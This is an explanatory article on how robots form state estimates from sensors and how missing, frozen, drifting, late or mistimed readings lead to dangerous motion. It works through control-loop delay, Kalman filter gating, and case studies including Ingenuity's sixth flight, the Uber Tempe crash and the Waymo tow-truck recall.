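# Sensor Failures and Stale State Estimates in Robots

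## How a robot forms its picture of the world, and how that picture fails

Cameras and other sensors measure a robot and its surroundings. Software uses the readings to estimate where things are, and motors carry out movements computed from that estimate. The motors still follow their commands when the readings are missing, false or out of date, so the robot moves quite precisely in response to a situation that does not exist or that ended, for example, a fifth of a second earlier.

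Consider a robot arm that moves cups from a conveyor belt beside it to a tray. One camera hangs above the belt and a smaller one is mounted on the arm's wrist. Sensors in the joints measure how far each joint has turned, a sensor in the gripper measures the gap between its two fingers, and a counter on the drive roller measures the belt's speed.

### From sensor to motor

A robot's state is the set of quantities that matter for its actions. For this arm, these are the angles and speeds of its joints, the opening of the gripper, and the position and speed of the cup. Software has to estimate the state because no sensor provides it exactly. The camera produces a grid of coloured dots, from which the software works out where the cup is, and even a joint sensor's reading is slightly off. The result, called the state estimate, can differ from the state. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026),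 a literature review by the head of the company STATE16, attributes the difference to noise, objects hidden from view, drift, delay, and conditions unlike those the system learned from.

Some of the difference between a robot's picture of the world and the world itself is unavoidable. LaValle (2020), in *Examples with Nature Sensing Actions*, describes a robot that is a single point on a plane. On each command it travels roughly the right distance in roughly the right direction, so after one move its possible positions fill a piece of a ring. A position sensor then gives a reading that may be off by up to one unit, so the robot must also be inside a disc around that reading. This narrows its possible positions to the region where the two shapes overlap. The region grows with the next move and shrinks again with the next reading. Without readings it only grows, so the estimate becomes less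 precise even when no part of the robot is broken.

Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors into one estimate. The arm's software might take the cup's position from the overhead camera and use the belt's speed to update that position between images. Proprioception is a robot's measurement of its own body, here the joint angles and the gripper opening.

A robot's policy is the function that turns observations into actions. An observation is the sensor data that reaches a policy or an estimator at one step. In many recent robots the policy is a neural network. The largest of these networks are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup on the tray") and output robot actions. Some also take proprioception, which is data about the robot's own configuration, such as the position of its hand. *How Should Vision-Language-Action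 Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes the input as an image, an instruction and a short history of that configuration. A network like this need not contain a variable for the cup's position. Any estimate of it is spread across the network's internal activity, where an engineer cannot simply read it off. A faulty image then goes directly into the network that chooses the movement.

Forming a picture of the world takes a robot time. If an arm's control loop runs 50 times a second, each control step lasts 20 milliseconds. A VLA model often takes longer than that to run once, so it outputs an action chunk, a sequence of future actions computed from a single observation. The control steps that pass while it computes are the inference delay. The time between a measurement's capture and its use is its staleness, or data age. Tests of robot policies have mostly ignored these delays.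 According to *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), standard benchmarks assume that observations stay complete, synchronised and consistent with one another throughout.

### What can arrive instead of a good reading

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. This helps engineers repair the sensor, but the estimator and the policy receive only data, and quite different causes can produce the same data. Sorting faults by the data they produce gives eight cases.

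The simplest sensor failure is that data stops arriving, for example because vibration has loosened a connector. The stand-alone motion sensor used for *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), a driving dataset, occasionally dropped out for up to 0.4 seconds, long enough for several camera images and laser scans to arrive without a matching motion measurement. Missing data can also look like a valid reading. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), on heavy wheeled robots, models a wheel-speed sensor with no signal as reading zero, which is also the correct reading for a stationary wheel.

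A frozen reading is an old value that keeps arriving as if it were new. For example, the camera's driver software may crash and leave the last good image in memory, where the rest of the system keeps fetching it. The arm then estimates that the cup has stopped, even though the belt is still moving. Possenti and colleagues released a fault-simulation toolkit in which a crashed camera driver leaves the last image in place, while a crashed lidar or radar driver leaves an empty frame.

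A biased reading is off by a constant amount, and a drifting one by an amount that grows. Heat can shift the calibration of a lidar or radar, and vibration can loosen a sensor's mount. If the overhead camera tips by one degree, a cup one metre below it appears about 1.7 cm from its true place. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which simulates faults in acceleration sensors, notes that a bias can be left over from an earlier drift.

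A spike is a sudden, large, brief deviation in a sensor reading. For example, a robot's estimate of a cup's position may jump half a metre to the left for one control step and then return. Laser light from a second lidar nearby can also enter the receiver of the robot's lidar and produce points where there is no object.

A late reading accurately describes the world at the moment it was captured and has the correct timestamp, but it is out of date when it arrives. Processing and transmission cause the delay, which varies. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the self-driving company Zoox, points out that measurements can arrive at different times even when the sensors share a clock and are triggered simultaneously.

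A correct measurement can carry the wrong timestamp. One common cause is a sensor with its own clock that runs slightly fast or slow. The motion sensor in the *Boreas Road Trip* dataset had this defect, so the dataset's makers recomputed its timestamps by counting messages, at 200.2 per second, from a deliberate jerk of the vehicle that a second motion sensor also recorded. Smaller offsets come from the measurement process itself. *i2Nav-Robot* (2025), another dataset, reports an offset of about 15 milliseconds between camera and motion sensor indoors, where exposures ran up to 30 milliseconds, and about 2 milliseconds outdoors, from filters inside the motion sensor. A wrong timestamp differs from a late reading because software can compensate for lateness if it has the true capture time, but a wrong timestamp makes that correction wrong too.

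A robot can also combine readings from different moments as though they were taken at the same time. The resulting state is incoherent because its parts were never all true at once. Sensors generally run independently, each with its own clock and sampling rate, as *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) explains. Even a single lidar scan mixes moments, because the scanner measures each direction at a slightly different time, a problem that *CATS-V2V* (2025) tackles for data shared between vehicles. A scanner that turns ten times a second spreads each scan over a tenth of a second. Fan and colleagues show the effect of mixing moments with a vehicle driving past two stationary cars at 30 miles an hour. When current lidar points are laid over a camera image 0.2 seconds old, the points miss the cars in the image.

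On the arm, the wrist camera is the part most prone to this problem. The software turns "10 cm ahead of the camera" into a place on the belt by adding the current position of the hand. If the hand has moved since the image was taken, the software calculates a position where the cup never was, even if the cup has not moved.

Finally, a robot's record of an object or part of its map can become outdated even while every sensor works. For example, somebody might move the tray when neither camera covers it. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a household case in which the robot's memory listed a Rubik's cube at the garage bench, but the cube was on the dining table. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes DynaMem, a memory system that deletes an entry once a depth camera finds free space at the recorded location. In changing surroundings, DynaMem completed 70% of pick-and-drop tasks, compared with 30%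 for a system with a fixed map. However, it still records a moved object at its old location until a new observation contradicts the entry.

### Faults that announce themselves, and faults that do not

Possenti and colleagues use definitions from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, such as the loose camera mount. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one, such as the 1.7 cm offset. A failure is the end of the intended behaviour, as when the gripper closes on air. Safety depends on whether the robot detects the error before the failure occurs.

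*Tureis* (2026), on smart-home sensors, separates fail-stop faults, which shut the sensor down, from faults that leave it running and producing wrong data. Fail-stop faults sound like the sort that announce themselves. They do so only if the software checks for missing messages and passes a gap on as a gap. The wheel sensor that reads zero is dead, and so is the crashed camera whose last image keeps coming, yet both go on supplying plausible data. So whether a fault announces itself depends at least as much on the software behind the sensor as on the sensor. (The form of the bad data also affects the movement that follows: Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, found that black and frozen camera images lead VLA models into different physical failures.)

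Drift is probably the hardest failure to notice, since no single reading stands out from the one before. Possenti and colleagues call it insidious because the system keeps operating while the agreement between its sensors gradually worsens.

A silent failure, as Or describes it, occurs when a system acts with apparent confidence on a picture of the world that is wrong, incomplete or physically impossible. His example is a warehouse robot with an old map that shows an aisle as free. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle, a check on the instruction "move to the target pallet" finds no problem, and the low-level controller accepts the speed command because it treats the map as valid. No component has crashed or raised an alarm. His formal definition is stricter and counts any movement that the system approved on insufficient evidence, even if the movement turns out to be harmless.

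Undetected bad data can do far more damage than missing data. Fan and colleagues trained a version of their object detector, which combines lidar, radar and cameras, on synchronised data. It found 37.6% of the pedestrians in a synchronised test set, 37.5% with the camera's contribution removed, and 5.7% with camera images 100 milliseconds old. For cars, the corresponding figures were 74.5%, 69.6% and 45.6%.

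That is partly because the detector was trained with missing sensors but never with late ones. The test data also belong to the company, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison. Still, the detector failed even though it received the time offset between the sensors as an input, so giving a network the age of its data does not help if it has not learned to use that information.

### What age costs

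For a late reading there is a simple estimate of the damage. If the software treats an old position as the current one, then

position error ≈ relative speed × data age.

When a camera image is 0.2 seconds old, a cup on a belt moving at 0.25 metres a second is 5 cm from where the image shows it. That is more than half the width of an ordinary cup, and enough for a gripper finger to hit the cup. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second moves 3 metres in the same time. The error depends on the object's speed relative to the camera, so a moving camera has the same effect as a moving object.

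Rotation adds an error that grows with distance:

position error ≈ turning rate × data age × distance,

with the turning rate in radians a second. A robot that turns at 60 degrees a second turns 6 degrees, or about 0.105 radians, in 0.1 seconds. If its software joins the old image to the new heading, an object 10 metres away shifts sideways by about 1 metre, and an object 1 metre away by only about 10 cm. A quick turn can therefore ruin the estimate of distant things while the near ones remain usable.

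The age of the observation behind a robot's action is easy to underestimate because it accumulates along the loop. The camera exposes the image, the image travels to the computer, the policy computes, and the arm then works through a chunk of actions, the last of which relies on the oldest data. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the common case in which the robot waits for each computation and then carries out H actions. With an inference delay of L control steps, the average age of the observation behind an action is L + (H − 1)/2 steps. For five actions of 50 milliseconds each and a delay of two steps, the average is four steps, or 0.2 seconds, which is twice the inference delay. The fifth action relies on an image 0.3 seconds old.

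Longer chunks make this worse. Cameras deliver 30 to 60 images a second, but *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that even the fastest VLA models of one leading type, which compute in tens of milliseconds, base half a second to two seconds of motion on a single observation. By the end of such a chunk, the cup on the belt has moved 12.5 to 50 cm.

The effect of a given error depends on how much error the task tolerates. Wen and colleagues tested simulated robots on targets moving at 0.1 metres a second. Adding 100 milliseconds of inference latency, during which a target moves one centimetre, cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Stale data explains only part of the drop, because the robot also paused during each computation, and pauses themselves reduce performance in tasks that need continuous motion. By contrast, in *Alpha*, Joy (2026) gave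 a simulated arm a description of the scene that was half a second old. The block had dropped 2.5 cm in that time, but the grasp could tolerate the error, which could not grow further because the block had come to rest on the table. This was a small study of a single task by one independent engineer.

Old data can cause a robot arm to fail even when the cup it is reaching for stands still, because the arm itself has moved. *Homeward* (2026) fed policies camera images and joint readings that were 0.25 seconds old, and the success rates of unmodified policies fell by 15 to 48 percentage points. It attributes the drop to action chunks planned from a position the robot has already left, which repeat motion it has already made. Mixing old and current data can also cause failures. In *LIBERO-VPro*, one of two cameras supplied outdated images while the other stayed current, and the average success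 rate of the VLA model π0.5 fell from 97.2% to 20.5%.

Engineers disagree about how best to protect robots from sensor failures and stale state estimates. Some want software to keep the estimate current and check it for signs of error. Others want to train the policy network to handle bad input. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026), for example, trains a policy on current images paired with deliberately outdated ones. Still others want to limit movement through a safety layer, a separate function that restricts or overrides motion regardless of what the policy commands. Real systems combine these approaches but differ in which one they rely on most.

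## How a false or old estimate becomes a dangerous movement

When a robot arm misjudges where a cup is, the usual result is one failed grasp. The gripper closes on air, the next image shows the cup still on the belt, and the arm tries again. New data keeps the error small. The danger begins when that correction goes wrong. It can come so late that it pushes the robot the wrong way, it can rest on a broken record of what another object has been doing, or it can stop coming while the robot keeps moving. (Sometimes one false conclusion is enough. Two Amazon delivery drones crashed in 2024 after false height readings led their software to shut off the motors, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi that had stopped after a collision drove on with a pedestrian underneath.)

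### Corrections that arrive late

A feedback controller measures how far the robot is from its target, commands a movement that reduces the difference, and measures again. Suppose a drone hovers over a marked spot and rocks slightly from side to side. With current data, the controller pushes the drone left whenever it is to the right of the spot, and the rocking dies down. With old data, the controller responds to where the drone was earlier. If the data is half a back-and-forth cycle old, the controller pushes right when the drone is already on the right, and every correction makes the rocking larger.

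Engineers express this lateness as an angle. One full swing counts as 360 degrees, or 2π radians, and the frequency of the swing is the number of radians it covers per second. Then

phase lag = frequency × delay.

A delay shifts fast signals by a larger angle than slow ones. The lag in radians is the signal's frequency, in radians a second, multiplied by the delay in seconds. *Time delays*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Frazzoli, 2010), derives this formula by delaying a sine wave. At 10 radians a second, or about 1.6 swings a second, a delay of 0.1 seconds gives a lag of 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. The delayed wave is as tall as the original, so a delay does not weaken fast signals as a smoothing filter would.

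How much lag a robot can take depends on its controller. Motors need time to speed up, so there is some lag in the loop even when the data is perfectly fresh. The frequency that matters is the crossover frequency, at which a disturbance that has gone once around the loop, from sensor to motor and back, returns at its original size. If the total lag at that frequency reaches 180 degrees, each correction comes half a swing late and the oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is the number of degrees left before that point. A delay reduces it, as Frazzoli shows, by a simple subtraction:

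phase margin with delay = phase margin without delay − crossover frequency × delay.

*Phase Margin*, lecture notes from the University of Illinois, gives a rule of thumb that a loop should stay stable when its phase shifts by up to 45 degrees. A controller that only just meets this rule, with a crossover frequency of 10 radians a second, becomes unstable at a delay of about 0.08 seconds, even if every measurement is accurate. If the data is 0.2 seconds old, a controller with the same 45-degree margin becomes unstable at a crossover frequency of about 3.9 radians a second, or 0.6 cycles a second.

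Controllers that react strongly to errors tolerate less delay. In an example from *Delay and delay margin*, a control engineering tutorial, raising the controller's gain (the strength of its response to a given error) tenfold cuts the longest delay the loop can tolerate from 3.49 seconds to 0.296 seconds. Frazzoli's example is stable at any gain without delay, but with a one-second delay it becomes unstable once the gain reaches about 2.26. One remedy he offers is to lower the gain, which also makes the robot slower to respond. These formulas assume a fixed delay and a controller whose response is proportional to the error, so they are only a rough guide for a neural policy.

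### Ingenuity's sixth flight

On 22 May 2021, a timing error made Ingenuity, NASA's small helicopter on Mars, swing back and forth in mid-flight. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, describes the flight in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. The plan was to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres southwest at 4 metres a second, turn south for 15 metres while photographing the terrain to the west, and then fly 50 metres northeast and land. Nearly all of the first leg went normally.

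Ingenuity estimated its position, speed and tilt by adding up the accelerations and rotations that its motion sensor measured. The control system reacted to this estimate 500 times a second. Small measurement errors accumulate, so a downward-facing camera took 30 images a second to correct the estimate. For each image, the software read the timestamp, predicted where rocks, ripples in the sand and other features should appear at that moment, and compared the prediction with the image. It treated any difference as an error in the estimate.

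About 54 seconds into Ingenuity's flight, a glitch lost a single image. At 30 images a second, that loss alone would probably have mattered little, but every later image arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The software therefore compared the view it predicted for one moment with a picture from another. It treated the mismatch as an error in position, speed or tilt, and adjusted an estimate that had not been wrong in that way. The control system responded to the altered estimate by moving the helicopter. Ingenuity oscillated for the rest of the flight, tilting by more than 20 degrees and drawing spikes of power.

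NASA's account does not give the size of the timing error. If it was one frame (a thirtieth of a second), a helicopter flying at 4 metres a second would move 13 cm in that time. Tilting makes the mismatch worse, because a camera 10 metres up that turns at 30 degrees a second sweeps across roughly another 17 cm of ground between frames. So once Ingenuity began to rock, the rocking added to the apparent errors, which may help explain why the oscillation did not die out.

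The helicopter still landed safely, within about 5 metres of the intended spot. Its designers had given the flight control system a large stability margin, which also covered timing errors, and the rotors, actuators and power supply could deliver the extra effort. They had also designed the software to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent, to keep the estimate smooth near the ground. Once the software stopped using the images, Ingenuity stopped oscillating, levelled out and touched down at the planned speed. The motion sensor alone would have drifted on a longer flight, but for those few seconds it gave a better estimate than it did when combined with wrongly timestamped images.

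The team suspected that the helicopter's other camera had caused the glitch. NASA explained in a later update that capturing that camera's 13-megapixel colour images put a heavy load on the processor, which may have disturbed the stream of navigation images. New software reduced the effect of lost images and worked well for 46 flights. NASA said that on flight 53, more images were lost than the software allowed for, and the helicopter's emergency landing routine took over.

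### A tracking history that keeps starting again

Robots also need to estimate where other things are going. Radar can measure how fast an object approaches, but to estimate the sideways speed of a person crossing a road, the robot needs several positions recorded at different times, called a tracking history. If software discards this history, it has to treat a moving object as if it had only just appeared.

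On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) states that the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software kept tracking an object there until the crash.

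The software assigned each object to a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history and the usual goal of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to follow that lane. When an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions in the next prediction. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. The table shows how this affected the predictions for the woman.

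| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
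| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the software changed her class, it had no history for her and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. Whenever a class held long enough for a new history to form, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle normally would. She was in fact walking straight across the road, which her successive positions would have shown if the software had used them as one series. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

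The lost time mattered because the car was travelling at about 20 metres a second. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that gradually, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was about 48 metres from the point of impact, and a correct prediction would have left just enough room to stop. The distance had fallen to about 28 metres at 1.5 seconds and 22 metres at 1.2 seconds, which was too short to stop in.

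Even after the software recognised the emergency, the car did not brake hard. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they had made the system suppress emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. That second ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a collision. For that situation, the engineers had provided only an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

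It is hard to say how much of this to blame on the discarded history, because the software also had no goal for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it had continually classed the object as a pedestrian, which it never did here. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. She would likely have had time to react if she had been attentive. The NTSB lists Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk and supervising operators among the contributing factors.

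After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the collision. The simulation tested several changes at once, including better recognition, so it does not show what keeping the earlier positions would have achieved alone.

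### A truck that did not move the way it pointed

A prediction can also fail when an object doesn't move the way the software assumes it will. Cars and trucks normally travel in roughly the direction they point. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so the pickup was partly in the centre turn lane and partly in the traffic lane to its right. A driverless Waymo car approaching from behind in that traffic lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car was carrying passengers, nobody was injured, and the damage was minor.

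Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The company does not claim that the sensors missed the pickup or measured its angle wrongly. Its formal filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), adds that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned well to one side, but gives no cause for the faulty prediction. A plausible explanation is that the software expected the pickup to leave the lane in the direction of its wheels or body, when it was following the tow truck.

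Both collisions were at low relative speed, so they are little evidence of how severe such an error could be, but they do show how easily it repeats. The second car made the same mistake within minutes, as one would expect of cars with the same software, whereas a person who had just hit the pickup would probably have kept away from it. Waymo began to install a correction nine days later, finished in January 2024, and filed a recall covering 444 vehicles in February.

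### A reach with a frozen image

Unlike the Uber and Waymo cars, which received new data until the moment of impact, a robot whose camera image has frozen receives none, but its policy may keep commanding movements as if new data were still arriving.

A reach along a straight line shows the effect. An arm starts at position 0, a cup stands 0.3 metres away, and the policy commands

velocity = 1 per second × (goal − seen position).

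The arm moves faster the farther it appears to be from the cup. With live images, it starts at 0.3 metres a second, slows to 0.15 by the halfway point, and comes to rest at the cup. Its position after t seconds is 0.3 × (1 − e^(−t)) metres. If the image freezes at the start, the seen position stays at 0, so the policy computes 1 × (0.3 − 0) at every control step and the arm moves at a constant 0.3 metres a second.

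| Time in seconds | Position with live images | Position with a frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 | 0.12 m | 0.15 m |
| 1 | 0.19 m | 0.30 m |
| 2 | 0.26 m | 0.60 m |
| 3 | 0.29 m | 0.90 m |

After one second the arm passes the goal at full speed. A real arm would knock the cup over and keep moving until it hit the conveyor frame or reached a joint limit, and even then the command would stay at 0.3 metres a second.

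For the first tenth of a second, the two arms are less than 2 millimetres apart, because a newly frozen image is still almost current. Suh and colleagues measured a similar pattern in VLA models. When the wrist camera was frozen, the models' commands matched the normal ones for about 20 control steps and then diverged.

The time from the image freezing to the arm passing the goal depends only on the gain, not on when the freeze happens. If the image freezes with the arm at 0.2 metres, the speed stays at 0.1 metres a second, and the arm again passes the goal one second later. With a gain of 10 per second instead of 1, the arm would pass the goal a tenth of a second after the freeze.

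A constant delay is far less harmful to this arm than a frozen image, because the delayed images eventually show that the arm has reached the cup. The arm may overshoot, but its phase margin is 90 degrees at a crossover frequency of 1 radian a second, so by the formula in *Delay and delay margin* it remains stable with images up to about 1.57 seconds old.

### Why nothing in the training data says stop

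A hand-written controller using the formula above would overshoot in the same way, because the formula does not include the age of the image. But an engineer can see this by reading the formula and add a rule, such as no movement on images more than 0.2 seconds old. A neural network has no such formula to read or change. Unless engineers add a check outside the network, whether the robot stops when an image is too old depends on what the network learned in training.

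Many policies learn by imitation. A person guides the robot through the task while a computer records the observation and the action at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each observation is close to the recorded action, for example by minimising

the sum of (policy's action − recorded action)² over all recorded pairs.

Each training pair combines an observation with the action taken at the same moment. At the start of the reach, an image of the hand at position 0 is paired with a velocity of 0.3 metres a second. At the end, an image of the hand at the cup is paired with a velocity of zero. The network learns to stop only from pairs of the second kind, so it stops when the image shows the hand at the cup. The frozen image still shows the hand at the start, so the policy keeps commanding 0.3 metres a second, which is the correct output for that image by the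 measure used in training.

The frozen image also looks normal. A black image may differ from everything in the training data, but the frozen image is a sharp picture of a scene that the network has processed many times. Its only fault is its age, which cannot be determined from a single image.

Giving the policy more inputs does not determine how it will respond to a frozen camera, because the demonstrations contain no frozen cameras. Suppose the policy also receives the last few images. In the demonstrations, the images stay the same only while the arm is at rest, before the person starts to move it or after the task is done. A run of identical images could therefore lead the network to start moving or to stay still, and no demonstration shows identical images while the arm is in motion. Adding joint angles leaves a similar gap. After one second of the frozen reach, the joint angles place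 the hand at the cup, while the image places it 0.3 metres away. No demonstration contains that combination, so the network's output might follow the joint angles and stop the arm, follow the image and keep it moving, or do neither.

The movement also depends on how the policy expresses its actions. Suppose it outputs half-second chunks copied from demonstrations of the normal reach. If a chunk consists of displacements from the arm's actual position, each one moves the arm another 12 cm forward, and it passes the cup after about 1.2 seconds. If the chunk consists of fixed positions in space, the arm moves 12 cm, jerks back to the start and repeats the same motion, because each new chunk begins at position 0. It never reaches the cup, but its sudden reversals twice a second are a hazard to anyone working beside it.

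## Keeping the estimate right and detecting when it is wrong

The arm with the frozen image moved past the cup because its software treated an old position as a current one. The software could also have stored an estimate of how far off that position might be and increased it at every control step without a new image. A simple rule, such as slowing the arm as the possible error approached the distance to the nearest obstacle, could then have stopped the arm before it hit the conveyor frame.

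Many researchers in state estimation and fault detection would say that a robot's main protection is an accurate estimate with a realistic measure of its uncertainty, and that these make the robot's actions safe. They have a good argument, because almost everything else in the robot depends on the estimate. A path planner and a safety layer that keeps the robot one metre from people both need the people's positions, and a safety layer with a wrong position enforces the limit in the wrong place. An estimator can also use physics to catch faults that nobody has recorded before. A heavy cart can't jump five metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so a reading that shows this must be wrong, whatever the cause. A robot that tracks its uncertainty can also slow down when its estimate is rough, instead of choosing between full speed and a stop.

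Miksits, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Control Co-Design for Risk-Aware Safety of Mobile Robots*, turn the view into an inequality. Their robot sends lidar scans over a network to a computer that represents its position as a cloud of weighted guesses. They measure uncertainty as the average distance between the estimate and the farthest guesses (the farthest 5%, say), and prove that the robot meets their safety condition if

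uncertainty ≤ distance from the estimated position to the nearest obstacle − safety margin.

With an obstacle 1.2 metres away and a margin of 0.5 metres, the uncertainty must not exceed 0.7 metres. The robot stays within this limit by sending scans more often or driving more slowly, using earlier measurements of the uncertainty at each combination of scan rate and speed to choose. The proof is about the cloud of guesses, so it applies to the real robot only if the cloud surrounds the robot's real position. Miksits and colleagues leave communication delays and lost data to future work, but delay can move the whole cloud to the wrong place.

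### Predict, compare, correct

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is the standard way to compute an estimate and its uncertainty. For example, a robot might drive along a warehouse aisle at 2 metres a second. Its wheel sensors measure how far it has rolled, and once a second a positioning system measures where it is along the aisle. This second measurement is called a position fix.

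The filter starts with an estimate of 10 metres and a variance of 0.02 square metres. The variance is the expected squared error. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical error, which here is 14 cm. The filter then repeats three steps.

In the **predict** step, the wheels measure 2 metres of travel, so the predicted position is 12 metres. Wheels slip a little, which adds 0.01 to the variance and brings it to 0.03.

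**Compare.** A fix of 12.3 metres arrives. The innovation, the difference between the reading and the prediction, is 0.3 metres. Some innovation is normal, because both the prediction and the fix contain errors. If the fix has a variance of 0.06, the expected variance of the innovation is

S = variance of the prediction + variance of the fix = 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09.

**Correct.** The filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the fix. The fraction is called the gain:

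gain = variance of the prediction / S = 0.03 / 0.09 = 1/3.

The new estimate is 12 + 0.3/3 = 12.1 metres. Its variance is (1 − 1/3) × 0.03 = 0.02, the same as at the start, so S stays at 0.09 in every later cycle.

The gain gives more weight to the more precise source. If the noise figures are right and the errors average out to zero, no other gain gives a smaller expected squared error. But the variance calculation does not use the fix of 12.3 metres, so the filter would have reported the same 14 cm if the fix had been 15 metres. The reported uncertainty comes entirely from the noise figures that an engineer supplied.

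Real filters track several quantities at once, with matrices in place of these numbers. In *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing*, Cellina, Corno and Savaresi (2025) use the same steps to track the position, speed and heading of rival race cars.

### Rejecting readings that do not fit

Since S gives the normal size of an innovation, a filter can use it to reject abnormal readings. The usual test rejects a reading if

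innovation² / S > 3.84.

If the noise figures are right and the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of good readings pass. The robot in the aisle accepts innovations of up to 0.59 metres. The fix of 12.3 metres gives 0.09/0.09 = 1 and passes, while a fix 5 metres off gives 278 and fails.

A threshold of 3.84 also rejects one good reading in twenty, so engineers often choose a looser one. *FusionCore* (Kharwar, 2026) describes an open-source filter that uses 10.83 for one-dimensional readings, which 99.9% of good readings pass, and 16.27 for three-dimensional GPS positions. A GPS spike of 500 metres scored 60,505 and left the estimate unchanged. However, with a threshold of 10.83, the robot in the aisle would accept an innovation of up to 0.99 metres.

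Wrongly rejecting a reading can also do harm. Cellina and colleagues use the same statistic to match each measurement to a car they are already tracking. A measurement too far from every tracked car starts a new track, which has no speed estimate until another measurement arrives because it has no history.

The test works well against a frozen sensor if another sensor measures the motion. If the positioning system keeps reporting 12 metres after the robot has rolled on to 14, the innovation is −2 metres and the statistic is 44. Slow drift is much harder to detect. If the fix drifts at a constant rate, the estimate follows it, and the innovation levels off at three times the drift per second because the gain is one third. Ignoring noise, a drift of up to 19 cm a second would pass the test indefinitely.

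### A constant delay that passes the test

Suppose every fix is 0.25 seconds late and the software treats it as current. At 2 metres a second, each fix places the robot 0.5 metres behind its true position. If the delay begins while the filter is otherwise correct, the statistic for the first late fix is 0.5²/0.09 = 2.8, so the fix passes. The table shows what happens next, leaving out random noise.

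| Late fix | Innovation | Innovation² / S | Error of the estimate afterwards | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 m | 2.8 | −0.17 m | 0.14 m |
| 2 | −0.33 m | 1.2 | −0.28 m | 0.14 m |
| 3 | −0.22 m | 0.5 | −0.35 m | 0.14 m |
| 5 | −0.10 m | 0.1 | −0.43 m | 0.14 m |
| 10 | −0.01 m | 0.0 | −0.49 m | 0.14 m |

Each correction moves the estimate closer to the late position, so the next late fix differs less from the estimate. After ten seconds the innovations average almost zero, as they would in a healthy filter. By then the estimate is off by half a metre, about 3.5 times the filter's reported standard deviation.

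With noise, the filter would reject the first late fix about 38% of the time. Rejection only postpones the error, because each one leaves the estimate more uncertain, which raises S and makes the next late fix more likely to pass. The jump at the start may not occur. If the delay is present from the beginning and the robot accelerates evenly from rest to 2 metres a second over four seconds, the lag grows gradually and, ignoring noise, the statistic stays at about 1 or below.

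The error becomes visible again when the robot changes speed. When the robot stops, the fixes catch up with its true position while the estimate is still half a metre behind. The innovations jump to about +0.5 metres, and the estimate creeps forward although the wheels aren't moving. An engineer who plotted the innovations against speed would see the pattern, but the test checks one reading at a time and accepts these readings too.

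### Using a late reading at the right time

A camera or its driver should record when the image was captured, ideally the middle of the exposure, because a timestamp added on arrival leaves out the delay. The sensors' clocks also have to agree. Engineers can trigger several sensors with one electrical pulse, or synchronize their clocks over a network with the Precision Time Protocol, which can hold the difference below a microsecond. With either method, the filter can work out how late the data is, though the data arrives no sooner.

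If a late reading has a correct timestamp, the filter can use it without pulling the estimate backwards. The filter stores its recent estimates and wheel readings, so it can compare the late reading with its estimate for the moment of capture and then repeat the predictions up to the present. For example, if a fix of 11.5 metres arrives 0.25 seconds late and the estimate for the moment of capture was also 11.5 metres, the innovation is zero instead of −0.5 metres, and the current estimate stays at 12 metres.

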